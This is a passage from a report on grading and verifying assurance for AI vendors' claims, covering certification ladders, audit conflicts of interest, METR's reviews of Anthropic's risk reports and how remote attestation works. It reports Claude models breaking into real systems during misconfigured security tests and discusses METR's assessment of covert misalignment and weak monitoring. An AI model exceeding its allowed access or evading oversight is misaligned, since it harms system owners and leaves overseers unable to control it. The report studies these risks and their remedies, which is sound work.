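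The levels within the Build track are easier to interpret because they all concern how hard the provenance is to forge. At level 1, forgery is trivial. At level 2, it takes a deliberate attack. The attack may be easy, but having to carry one out deters people who could lose their jobs or face prosecution. At level 3, the forger has to exploit a vulnerability that most attackers lack the ability to exploit.

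SLSA's current principles recommend using tracks, which are separate scales, "sparingly", as a last resort for threats unrelated to those in an existing track. They also defend levels on the grounds that even someone with passing familiarity can see that level N is better than level N−1.

A working draft of another track is a close precedent for grading hardware attestation. SLSA's *Build Environment track* concerns the machine on which a build runs, and it names a root of trust for each level:

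- Level 1 relies on signed provenance for the build image, the template from which the platform creates the machine.
- Level 2 relies on the cloud provider's software to report that the machine started from the expected image.
- Level 3 relies on hardware to check the provider's software as well.

Hardware is thus at the top of its own track and does not raise a project's level on the Build or Source tracks. The draft also lists the risks that remain at level 3, so buyers can see both what to trust and what the level does not cover. These risks include physical access to the machine and side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from effects such as timing.

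Two other features of SLSA matter for the hospital's purchase. First, a package's level doesn't depend on the levels of its components. Similarly, strong evidence about the vendor's software reveals little about the model the vendor bought from someone else. Second, the early version of SLSA explained how to produce provenance but not how to verify it, even though most of the protection comes from comparing the provenance with what the buyer expected. The hospital would have the same gap if it received a signed report and nobody there checked it.

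### Common Criteria and product profiles

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls. Thirty-one nations use it, according to the National Information Assurance Partnership, which oversees US evaluations (NIAP, 2023). The standard has seven Evaluation Assurance Levels, EAL 1 to EAL 7. At higher levels the laboratory examines more design evidence, tests more thoroughly and searches harder for vulnerabilities. EAL 7 requires formal, mathematical verification of the design.

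An EAL grades how rigorously a laboratory evaluated a product's security claims. The vendor chose which security functions and which parts of the product the evaluation covered, unless it followed a protection profile, a standard set of requirements for one type of product. Two firewalls at EAL 4 might therefore have passed quite different tests.

In Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007), Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, complained that evaluators up to EAL 4 were "testing the paperwork" rather than the product. This was an exaggeration, since the standard requires some independent testing even at EAL 1 and a review of part of the source code at EAL 4. But higher levels did require more documents. Corsec's *NIAP's Targeted Assurance Protection Profiles*, by a consultancy that helps vendors through evaluations, describes an "arms race" in which evaluations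 became slower and more expensive, and gives this as part of NIAP's reason for changing its approach.

Federal News Network's *NSA revamps processes to more quickly approve commercial technology* reports that US officials found the results too subjective and hard to apply, because two laboratories could evaluate the same product and reach very different conclusions depending on what each chose to measure. This was another reason NIAP moved to protection profiles, which specify both the security functions and the tests for a product type. Working groups of officials, vendors, academics and users write the profiles.

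*EAL Certification is Dead*, a blog post by the vendor Forum Systems, dates the change to October 2009. It says that vendors had been getting narrow parts of their products evaluated and then advertising the level without stating the evaluation's limits. The post is weak evidence of how often this happened, but the rules did allow it.

In the US, NIAP replaced its ladder of levels with protection profiles, which are closer to checklists, whereas the other two revisions replaced one ladder with several. A product either meets the profile for its type or it doesn't. Buyers can compare results within a type, but someone has to write a profile for every type and keep it up to date.

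Other countries accepted part of this approach. In September 2012 the committee that manages the international recognition agreement endorsed shared profiles as a way to get repeatable and comparable results. According to the CCRA vision statement, all member nations agreed on the idea, but two objected to a plan to recognise other certificates only up to EAL 2. atsec (2013), a commercial testing laboratory, found that none of the 119 protection profiles on the Common Criteria website had been developed jointly by nations under the new plan. It also argued that profiles could not make results comparable while the agreement did not specify how competent laboratories and national schemes had to be.

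Many buyers still wanted numbered levels. atsec (2012) reported trouble persuading vendors to accept the US policy. The vendors were used to moving from one EAL to the next, and they said their own customers kept asking for higher levels. atsec is a laboratory that earns fees from evaluations, so it isn't neutral, but its account is plausible because a buyer can write "EAL 4" in a tender document without knowing what a firewall profile contains.

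### Schemes that use a ladder

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, which are the chips, devices and programs that hold keys and encrypt data. The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 defines three levels for European certification schemes to use. Singapore's Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme, launched in 2020, rates consumer devices such as routers and cameras at one of four levels.

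| Scheme | Lower levels | Upper levels | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIPS 140-3 (physical requirements) | 1: ordinary production-grade parts; 2: seals or coatings that show tampering | 3: a strong case, and keys erased if someone opens a cover; 4: detection of break-ins from any direction | An accredited laboratory at every level |
| EU Cybersecurity Act | Basic: at least a review of technical documents | Substantial: also tests of security functions; high: also penetration tests against skilled attackers | The manufacturer, if the scheme allows it, at basic only; outside bodies above that |
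| Singapore's label | 1: basics such as no shared default passwords; 2: also secure development practices | 3: also analysis of the software; 4: also penetration tests | The developer declares levels 1 and 2; a laboratory tests for levels 3 and 4 |

FIPS 140-3 requires an outside laboratory to test modules at every level, so a buyer can take a higher number to mean better hardware rather than a less biased examiner. The physical requirements would matter to the hospital because the vendor or its cloud provider keeps the machine in its own building, where a seal and a mechanism that erases keys offer very different protection.

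The standard also combines an overall level with separate grades. Laboratories grade a module in 11 areas, including physical security, authentication and self-tests, and the overall level is the lowest grade in any area that applies. The certificate lists the areas whose grade differs from the overall level, so a buyer can see where the module exceeds it.

The EU Cybersecurity Act defines three assurance levels, with higher levels addressing more capable attackers. "Basic" addresses known, basic risks, "substantial" addresses attackers with limited skills and resources, and "high" addresses state-of-the-art attacks by people with significant skills and resources. The choice of level depends on the risk of the product's intended use. The Act permits self-assessment only for low-risk products at the basic level, and the manufacturer then takes sole responsibility for the statement of conformity.

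EUCC, Europe's certification scheme based on the Common Criteria, shows how a scheme can keep ranked levels despite the criticism of EALs. It assigns "substantial" or "high" according to one component of the EALs, how deeply the laboratory searched for vulnerabilities. The two lowest grades for that search count as substantial and the three highest count as high. EUCC doesn't allow self-assessment.

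The levels of Singapore's label differ in both what they require and who vouches for it. Level 2 adds requirements to level 1, but the developer still vouches for everything. Level 3 brings in an outside laboratory. The evidence therefore changes much more between levels 2 and 3 than between levels 1 and 2, although both steps look the same size to a shopper.

### Choosing between a ladder and separate scales

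The best argument for a ladder is that people can use it without training. A clinic with no security staff can ask for "level 3 or above", and a vendor can see what to improve next. Separate scales quickly become hard to read. Three scales with four levels each allow 64 combinations, and the eight-entry vector for hardware evidence, with four tiers per entry, allows 65,536.

A ladder also gives lawmakers a short phrase to cite, as when Singapore made its lowest level compulsory for home Wi-Fi routers in 2021. This advantage is limited, because a rule can just as easily name a minimum on each of several scales, as US agencies already do with IAL, NIST AAL and FAL.

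The argument for separate scales is that independence, hardware strength and scope can vary separately. One chatbot vendor might have well-protected hardware but no outside assessor, while another might have an independent auditor who left out the customised model. The evidence alone doesn't determine which vendor should rank higher, because that depends on whether the hospital worries more about a dishonest vendor or an overlooked component. A scheme that publishes a single number makes that choice for every buyer.

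Using the lowest grade as the overall grade, as FIPS 140-3 does, avoids overstating any property. But a vendor that is strong on independence and weak on hardware gets the same overall grade as one that is weak on both, and the second vendor can't raise its grade by improving only one. SLSA's maintainers abandoned their first set of levels because of the same problem.

Level schemes seem to work best when one property rises and the others stay fixed or clearly follow from it. The audit levels for AI companies come fairly close to this, since each level assumes a company more willing to deceive than the one before. OVERT's levels add active controls, then receipts, then independence, which makes them more like SLSA's early levels.

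This pattern is a reasonable guide to design, but the histories are weak evidence that either design produces better security. The reasons given for the changes are explanations from the bodies that made them, not measurements of fraud, breaches or buyers' mistakes. Each revision also changed several things at once. NIST's *Change Log* records new rules on stored secrets and account recovery in the same revision that introduced the three scales, so a fall in impersonation after 2017 would not have shown that the scales caused it. A ladder's survival doesn't prove much either, because the EU's levels are written into a law that is slow to amend.

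A scheme for AI attestations could publish separate grades for independence, root of trust and scope, and give the lowest as a summary for buyers who want one number. Regulators and large buyers would set a minimum for each grade. The hospital might require an outside assessor and a scope that includes the exact model and guardrail in service, but accept modest physical protection if it trusts the cloud provider. None of these grades measures how often the medical advice is wrong, so a profile for patient-facing chatbots could specify the tests behind claim (c), that harmful medical advice is rare.

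## The record of self-attestation and outside audits

Attestations at the lower levels rest on the word of the company itself or of an auditor whom the company often chooses and pays. Investigators in other industries have checked both kinds of statement against the facts, and their results can help a hospital decide how far to trust a chatbot vendor's letter or an auditor's report. There is less evidence from AI companies, and much of it concerns one developer, Anthropic.

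### Self-attestation when someone checks

Energy Star is a US government label for energy-efficient products. In 2009 manufacturers could get it largely by reporting their own figures. They had good reason to want it, because the federal government had set aside nearly $300 million for rebates on labelled products, according to Government Executive's *Energy Star program comes under attack* (2010).

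Between June 2009 and March 2010, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, set up four fake companies and submitted 20 nonexistent products to the Energy Star program (GAO, *Energy Star Program*, 2010). The program approved 15 of the products, including a gas-powered alarm clock, rejected two and never responded about the other three. According to The Day's *GAO gets Energy Star approval for phony products*, real companies then asked to buy two of the approved products because Energy Star had listed the fake firms as partners.

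GAO's test showed that dishonest applicants could easily get the label, but it did not measure how many labelled products were below standard. According to Green Building Advisor's *The Energy Star Audit Wobble*, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) replied that tests of products already on sale and policing by competitors protected the label. There is some support for this, since the EPA's own inspector general tested 60 labelled products for a 2009 report and all but one met the standard. The government still tightened the rules, requiring manufacturers to submit laboratory results before they could use the label. Wendt's *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements and Enforcement* attributes the change to the embarrassment caused by GAO's report.

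Real manufacturers probably did better than GAO's fake ones because they had brands to protect and because anyone could buy a refrigerator and measure it. The hospital can likewise test its vendor's claim (c), that harmful medical advice is rare, by asking the chatbot questions. But it can't easily see from outside which model is in service, claim (a), or whether guardrail G screened a particular reply, claim (b).

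Defence contractors' cybersecurity is a closer match for those two claims, because the Defense Department doesn't normally see inside its suppliers' networks. Contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified information must meet 110 security requirements, and for years the department mostly relied on them to confirm their own compliance. The department's inspector general (2019) found in *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks and Systems* that the contractors it examined did not consistently meet the requirements. Some lacked basic protections such as strong passwords and a second login factor. The department had not checked their networks before awarding the contracts.

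From late 2020, contractors had to score themselves on a scale from −203 to 110 and file the result. One of them, MORSECORP, filed a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022, a consultant it had hired told the company that the true score was −142. MORSECORP left the 104 in place until June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena. It acknowledged these facts in a 2025 settlement with the Justice Department and paid $4.6 million to resolve the case, which a whistleblower had brought. The case shows how wrong a self-assessment can be, but such cases come to light because somebody sues, so they can't be used to estimate how often self-assessments are wrong.

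The department's remedy was the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), whose rules took effect in December 2024. CMMC has three levels:

- Level 1 covers 15 basic requirements, and the contractor assesses itself every year.
- Level 2 covers all 110 requirements. Some contractors may assess themselves, but most need an accredited outside assessor every three years.
- Level 3 adds 24 requirements against more capable attackers, and government staff do the assessment.

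A senior official of the company must also affirm every year that it still complies. The department began phasing the levels into contracts in November 2025, mainly with self-assessments, and scheduled wider use of outside assessments at level 2 for November 2026. It is too early to know whether the outside assessors are more accurate.

CMMC kept some self-attestation. The department estimated that about 63% of the companies affected would need only level 1. It also estimated that a small company would spend about $37,000 on a level 2 self-assessment and about $105,000 on an outside one.

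### The US software attestation form

The US government also tried self-attestation for nearly all the software it bought. Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026) recounts how a 2021 executive order led to two memoranda in which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies to have each vendor attest that it had developed its software in line with NIST's guidance. The cybersecurity agency CISA wrote a common form for these attestations.

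OMB withdrew the requirement on January 23, 2026. In its new memorandum, OMB called the old process "unproven and burdensome", as quoted in Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026). According to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026), OMB also faulted the old rules for ignoring insecure hardware and diverting agencies from requirements suited to their own needs. Mondaq's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* notes that agencies may still ask vendors for the form but no longer have to.

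Some people in the field disagreed. A former Biden administration official told CyberScoop (*OMB rescinds 'burdensome' Biden-era secure software memo*) that the rescission was the Trump administration's first major step back on cybersecurity policy. Lipner wrote *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* for SAFECode, a software industry group whose members had to sign the forms. SAFECode did not find the form especially burdensome, since a company with a mature security program produces the necessary records anyway. It mainly objected that the form covered only part of NIST's recommended practices.

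Neither argument depends on how many of the forms were false, which is what a buyer would most want to know. The episode is therefore better evidence about the politics of self-attestation than about its accuracy. It also suggests that designing an AI scheme around a government form is risky, because the next administration can make the form optional.

### The case for self-attestation

A vendor can sign a statement in a day, and all vendors can do so at the same time. Even the lightest audit that Brundage and colleagues propose takes weeks and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. Without a signed statement, the cafeteria-menu chatbot would realistically have no assurance at all.

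The signature also makes a lie easier to punish. MORSECORP's security would have been just as weak if nobody had asked for a score, but filing a specific number that turned out to be false gave the government a clear claim against it and a whistleblower a financial reason to come forward. A brochure promising "industry-leading security" would have given them a much weaker case.

How well this deters lying depends on the chance of getting caught. A vendor that cares only about money will make a false statement if

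gain from the lie > chance of detection × penalty

With a penalty of $4.6 million and a 10% chance of detection, any lie worth more than $460,000 is profitable on average. For claims (a) and (b), the chance of detection could be well below 10% because the evidence sits on the vendor's own machines. The False Claims Act, the US law behind the MORSECORP case, protects federal money, so the contract and ordinary fraud law would govern a purely private dispute. The hospital can better deter lying by having a named executive sign precise claims and by reserving and sometimes using a right to inspect the logs.

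None of this helps when the vendor believes its own false statement. Liability discourages lies, but honest mistakes need someone to look for them.

### AI companies' statements about themselves

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments they had made to the US government in 2023. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83%. On the commitment to protect model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

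These scores measure what the companies disclosed publicly. The study shows that outsiders often had no way to tell whether a company had kept its promise. It doesn't show that 11 companies left their weights unprotected, because a company could have excellent security and still score zero if it disclosed nothing about it.

A commitment also differs from an attestation because the company can change it, even after buyers have relied on it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange in which the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for dropping a promise to slow or stop development unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility and listed costly safety measures the company had taken that year.

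Anthropic's disclosures give examples of honest error. In July 2026 it reported three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts to find these incidents. That search missed some transcripts, and in August staff found a fourth incident while assembling material for an outside evaluator. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

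The July statement was thus incomplete, although the company had good reason to get it right and had already admitted the embarrassing part. The company found the gap while preparing to show the records to an outsider, before the outsider had examined anything. This is only one case, but it suggests that preparing for an audit can uncover errors that a count of auditors' findings would not include.

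Another example bears directly on claim (b). According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap, which it had not noticed earlier, in its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. Classifiers are a type of guardrail. During those months, a manager at Anthropic could have sincerely signed a statement that the guardrail was working. The hospital's vendor, which is likely to have fewer staff watching its guardrail, could make the same mistake.

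### Audits that may be only paper

An outside audit should catch such errors, but critics object that audits often just add paperwork. A case that began in March 2026 lends this objection some support. The start-up Delve sells software that helps companies get through security audits. Many of its customers wanted a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on how a service company protects data. Delve had promised to cut the work from months to days. One of its founders told Inc., for *The Delve Scandal*, that it had more than 1,000 customers.

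In *Delve*, DeepDelver, an anonymous group who describe themselves as former customers, alleges that many of the resulting reports were fabricated and that Delve hosted web pages listing security measures its clients had never put in place. The group worked from a leaked spreadsheet and leaked reports. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the main evidence is that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical, down to the grammatical errors, and that some drafts already contained the auditor's conclusions. The group also alleges that Delve steered customers to audit firms that approved whatever they received.

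Delve denies this, saying that it supplies software and templates and that independent, licensed auditors write and issue the final reports. Wemoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, a hostile account, reports that Delve's chief executive called the source a hacker rather than a whistleblower. It also reports a class action.

The allegations are unproven. Of the two main pieces of evidence, similar wording is weak by itself, because audit firms reuse standard text. A conclusion written before the auditor had seen the evidence would be much more serious. Even on Delve's account, customers had little reason to question the auditors' work, because they were paying for a quick, clean report. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if the certifications are flawed, companies that relied on them may be liable.

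The hospital should ask its vendor for the full report rather than the certificate, and look for details specific to that vendor, such as the guardrail's name, the test dates and the exceptions the auditor found. A report with no exceptions and no such details is weak evidence, even if an honest auditor signed it.

### The Gujarat experiment

How reliable an audit is seems to depend heavily on who hires the auditor. The best evidence comes from a randomised experiment with factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's environmental regulator and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The state required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit of their emissions, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

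The experiment ran for two years and covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under a reformed system and left 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not shop for a lenient one.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, whatever they found.
- Independent engineers revisited a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements.
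- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the solid matter in smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors' readings tended to fall just below the limit, as one would expect if they had started from the result the plant's owners wanted.

Auditors in the reformed system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so better auditors don't explain the difference. Plants under the new system cut their average pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old one. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which were the most likely to face penalties from the regulator.

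The experiment supports the objection for the old system, where audits were close to worthless as evidence. Under the new system, audits gave the regulator accurate information and led plants to pollute less. But the researchers changed how auditors were chosen, how they were paid and how their work was rechecked all at once, so the main comparison can't show which change had the most effect. A scheme that copies only one of them may not get the full benefit.

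Research on credit ratings points the same way. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) examines the agency S&P around 1974, when it stopped charging investors for its ratings and began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's already charged issuers. S&P's ratings had been lower than Moody's for the same bonds, and after the switch they rose to about the same level. This was not a randomised experiment, but it involves wealthy, well-known firms with reputations to lose, so the pattern found in Gujarat isn't limited to small auditors in a weakly policed market.

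AI audits have the same conflict of interest, but some of the remedies are harder to copy. The engineers in Gujarat could put a probe in the same chimney and compare both readings with a legal limit. A second team could check claim (b) in a similar way, by sending test requests and comparing the vendor's logs with its own. Claim (c) has no agreed unit of harm, so two honest auditors could disagree. Random assignment also needs a supply of interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had one, but few organisations can evaluate the most advanced AI models. Random assignment would be more practical for vendors of ordinary chatbots, especially if several hospitals paid into a common fund that chose the auditor.

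### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The most detailed public record of outsiders checking an AI developer comes from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. In 2026 it reviewed parts of two risk reports in which Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic argued in its February report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but not with the argument for it. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too crudely worded to show much, and the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone, but was persuaded by other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

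In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) did the same for part of the August report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued on several separate grounds that there was low risk from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developer did not intend. It claimed that the models were unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit any harm.

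Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause it rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards would prevent it. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one.

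The reason the models were judged safe matters more to a relying party than the verdict. A conclusion based on working safeguards might carry over to the next model, but one based on the models lacking certain abilities no longer holds when a more capable model arrives. Someone who read only that METR agreed the risk was low wouldn't know which reason the conclusion depended on.

The reviewers had also read the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These examples led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They did not change their overall verdict, but they became less confident in one of the safeguards it relied on.

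The review was light. It relied only on Anthropic's internal report, so it had less access than even audit AAL-1, at which auditors also query the models. METR's access then grew. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk team, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

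With this greater access, METR reached a more critical finding about the August report's section on AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but it thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the report. In public, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In private, it added that a factor above 2 was plausible, and METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied 1.97. The public statement may have been literally true, but "roughly two" would have given readers a better idea of the evidence.

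### How independent METR is

Anthropic has had some control over what METR publishes, though the terms have changed. For a September evaluation of the model Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) drafted a summary that Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved it. For the October review, Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing, and METR reports that it changed none of its conclusions. In November, Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had done so. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers.

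That reason is plausible, but the public still has to take the conclusion largely on trust. METR reduced the problem by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The hospital could ask for the same kind of table in a vendor's audit report, so that it at least knows which conclusions rest on evidence it can't see.

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. It takes no cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models. It has about 35 employees, against thousands at Anthropic, and Anthropic can end the arrangement. SE Gyges also suspects that a grant to METR came indirectly from investors in Anthropic, but concedes that this is unproven.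 In an older post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR says it does not intend to present itself as an auditor or as a source of meaningful oversight.

METR said publicly that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, which suggests that it doesn't simply approve what it reads. But in all three of its reviews of the risk reports, it agreed that the risk was low or very low. An accurate reviewer would have reached that verdict if the risk really was low, and so would a reviewer who was reluctant to offend. In Gujarat, other engineers repeated the auditors' measurements, which showed which auditors were honest and which were compliant.

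| Arrangement | Who chooses the examiner | Who pays | Who rechecks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | No systematic recheck |
| Gujarat, reformed system | Random assignment | A central pool, at a fixed fee | Independent engineers, on a random sample |
| CMMC level 2, outside assessment | The contractor | The contractor | The Defense Department may reassess |
| METR's reviews of Anthropic | Anthropic | No fee, but free use of models | No standing second team |

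By these measures, METR's arrangement is better than Gujarat's old system in how the auditor is paid, but no better in how the auditor is chosen or whether its work is rechecked. CMMC's outside assessments have the conflict of interest that the Gujarat reform removed, although the rules bar an assessor from also working as the contractor's consultant.

Gujarat's auditors also reported to a regulator that could shut down a plant, while METR can only publish. The hospital has more power over its vendor than METR has over Anthropic. It could choose the auditor itself, pay a fixed fee, have a second team repeat a random sample of the tests, and withhold part of the vendor's payment if the two teams' results differ.

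## How remote attestation works, step by step

Remote attestation lets the hospital check, at the start of every session, which software the vendor's server is running, whereas an auditor who inspects the vendor's servers in March can't show what they run in April. The server's main processor signs a short report about the software it loaded, and the hospital's computer examines the report before sending a patient's question. The check is relevant to claim (a), about which model is in service, and claim (b), about whether guardrail G screens every reply.

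A complete check has five steps:

1. The hospital sends the server a nonce, a long random number that it uses only once.
2. The chatbot program gives the processor a hash of the nonce and of the key that protects the session.
3. The processor signs a report containing that hash, a measurement m of the program, and the versions of its own firmware.
4. The hospital verifies the signature and compares the report's contents with the values it expects.
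5. If everything matches, the hospital sends the patient's question. Otherwise it closes the connection.

### The chip's key and its certificates

The signature has to come from hardware. *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations* (Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues, 2026) points out that if ordinary software could produce the signature, a dishonest operating system could send exactly the same report.

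*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes how AMD keeps the signing key away from other software. AMD fuses a secret into each chip during manufacture. The AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the chip, derives a signing key from this secret and the firmware versions. AMD then signs a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to that chip running that firmware.

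To check a report, the hospital follows a chain of signatures. AMD's root key signs an intermediate key's certificate, the intermediate key signs the chip's certificate, and the chip's key signs the report. No higher key signs the root certificate, so the hospital needs its own copy in advance. Asad and colleagues warn that a verifier that downloads the root certificate for each check could receive a fake one from an attacker on the network.

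The chain shows that AMD made the chip, but not how well. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Attestation Framework Part 2* (2026), a draft for public comment, acknowledges that part of the trust has to come from design reviews, audits of manufacturing and physical security.

### Isolation and memory encryption

A signed hash of the program would be of little use if the server's operator could then change the program in memory. Cloud servers usually run several virtual machines under a control program called a hypervisor, which can normally read and alter everything in the virtual machines' memory. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX turn a whole virtual machine into a TEE, known as a confidential virtual machine, and are designed to protect it from a malicious hypervisor.

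On AMD chips, the memory controller encrypts each confidential virtual machine's memory with a separate key that the hypervisor never holds. The hypervisor still controls which physical memory each address maps to, so with encryption alone it could restore old encrypted data or swap two pieces without being able to read them. The hardware prevents this by checking each relevant memory access against a protected table of memory assignments. It also encrypts the processor's registers whenever the virtual machine pauses.

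The hypervisor can still shut the virtual machine down, slow it or observe the timing of its operations. The isolation also doesn't stop an attacker from exploiting a bug in the chatbot program with a malicious message, because the message arrives through a legitimate channel.

### What the measurement covers

In its simplest form the measurement is m = Hash(program). An AMD chip builds it up as it loads the virtual machine, one page of memory at a time:

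m<sub>i</sub> = Hash(m<sub>i−1</sub>, Hash(page<sub>i</sub>), address<sub>i</sub>, type<sub>i</sub>, permissions<sub>i</sub>)

The final value is the m in the report. Because each step includes the previous result, changing one byte, loading the pages in a different order or putting a page at a different address gives a different m.

In a typical AMD set-up, m covers the start-up firmware, the core of the operating system and its settings, an initial set of files, and the processor's starting state. It doesn't cover anything the machine loads later from a disk or the network. This matters for claim (a), because a large model's weights are usually stored on a disk.

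Designers can extend the coverage by having each layer of software measure the next before starting it, which Birkholz and colleagues call layered attestation. For example, the vendor could put the expected hash of the weights in the part of the program that m covers, and have the program load only weights that match it. Anyone who knew m and had read the program would then know which weights it used.

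Intel's TDX offers another method. Besides a launch measurement, it has registers for software that loads afterwards. The documentation of Umbra, a small project that uses TDX, assigns one register to the operating system's files and another to the application. Such registers allow additions but not deletions, because each update hashes the old value together with the new item:

new value = Hash(old value, new item)

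The hospital also needs to know who can log in to the protected machine. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) note in *ENCLAVEX* that an administrator of Kubernetes, a program many companies use to manage their servers, can normally open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine and read its data. Doing so does not change the launch measurement. This access matters to the hospital because the administrator probably works for the vendor, whose claims the hospital wants to check. The paper's design gives decryption keys only to an application that has passed attestation, and it disables the features that copy memory to a file.

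### The nonce and the signed report

A genuine report doesn't expire, so a vendor could save Monday's report, change the software on Tuesday and then send the saved report. The nonce prevents this replay because the hospital picks a new one for each check, and a saved report can't contain a number the hospital hadn't yet chosen.

An AMD report is about 1 kilobyte long. Its main contents are:

- the measurement m;
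- 64 bytes of data chosen by the program;
- settings, including whether the operator may debug the virtual machine;
- firmware versions;
- an identifier for the chip;
- the signature over all of the above.

The program puts the nonce in the 64 bytes, along with anything else the chip must sign. Since the space is small, the program usually combines several items in one hash. To tie a report to one reply, it can include d = Hash(input, output), as the guardrail prototype by Jin and colleagues did.

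The chip signs these 64 bytes without checking what they mean. A program that invented a reply and hashed it would get an equally valid signature. The hospital can rely on d only because m identifies the program, and someone has read that program and confirmed that it calculates d from the real input and output.

### Binding the session to the report

Even a fresh report can come from the wrong machine. Suppose the vendor runs the approved program on one server and an altered version on another. The hospital connects to the altered version, which passes the nonce to the approved server and returns that server's genuine report. The signature, m and nonce are all correct, but the patient's question goes to the altered version.

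To prevent this, the program generates a new key pair inside the confidential virtual machine for the encrypted connection and keeps the private key there. It puts a hash of the public key in the report, and the hospital checks that the hash matches the public key used at the other end of its connection. The altered server can forward the report, but it can't complete the connection without the private key. Umbra gets a similar result by hashing the nonce with a value derived from the encrypted session.

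This protection also depends on m, since a badly written program could leak the private key.

### Where the expected values come from

The hospital needs an expected value of m to compare with the one in the report, and that value is useful only if someone has examined the program it was computed from.

Published source code lets outsiders read the program and look for ways that a reply could bypass G. To check that the file on the server came from that source, they also need a reproducible build, a process that turns the same source into an identical file every time. Even a different time stamp inside the file or a slightly newer component changes m. For AMD machines, the free tool sev-snp-measure calculates the expected m from the firmware, the operating system files, the settings and the number of virtual processors.

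A transparency log helps with updates. If the vendor releases a new version every week and announces a new m each time, it could give most customers one value and this hospital another, for a version with a weaker G. If the hospital's software accepts only values listed in a public log that nobody can edit unnoticed, the vendor has to list the weaker version where other people can see it. The log doesn't stop a bad release, and it helps only if outsiders watch it and compare their copies of it.

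If a vendor refuses to publish its source code, an auditor could read the code in confidence, build it and publish the approved m. The hospital would have to trust the auditor's judgment of the code, but it could check for itself that the server was running the approved build, which an auditor on a yearly visit can't do.

Some systems accept any program signed with an approved key, so that the hospital doesn't need a new m for every update. AMD's optional version of this, the identity block, contains the expected m and a signature. The chip won't start the virtual machine if its measurement differs from the expected m, and later reports identify the signer's key. If the vendor holds the signing key, the hospital has to trust the vendor about every new version, so it would be safer for the auditor to hold it.

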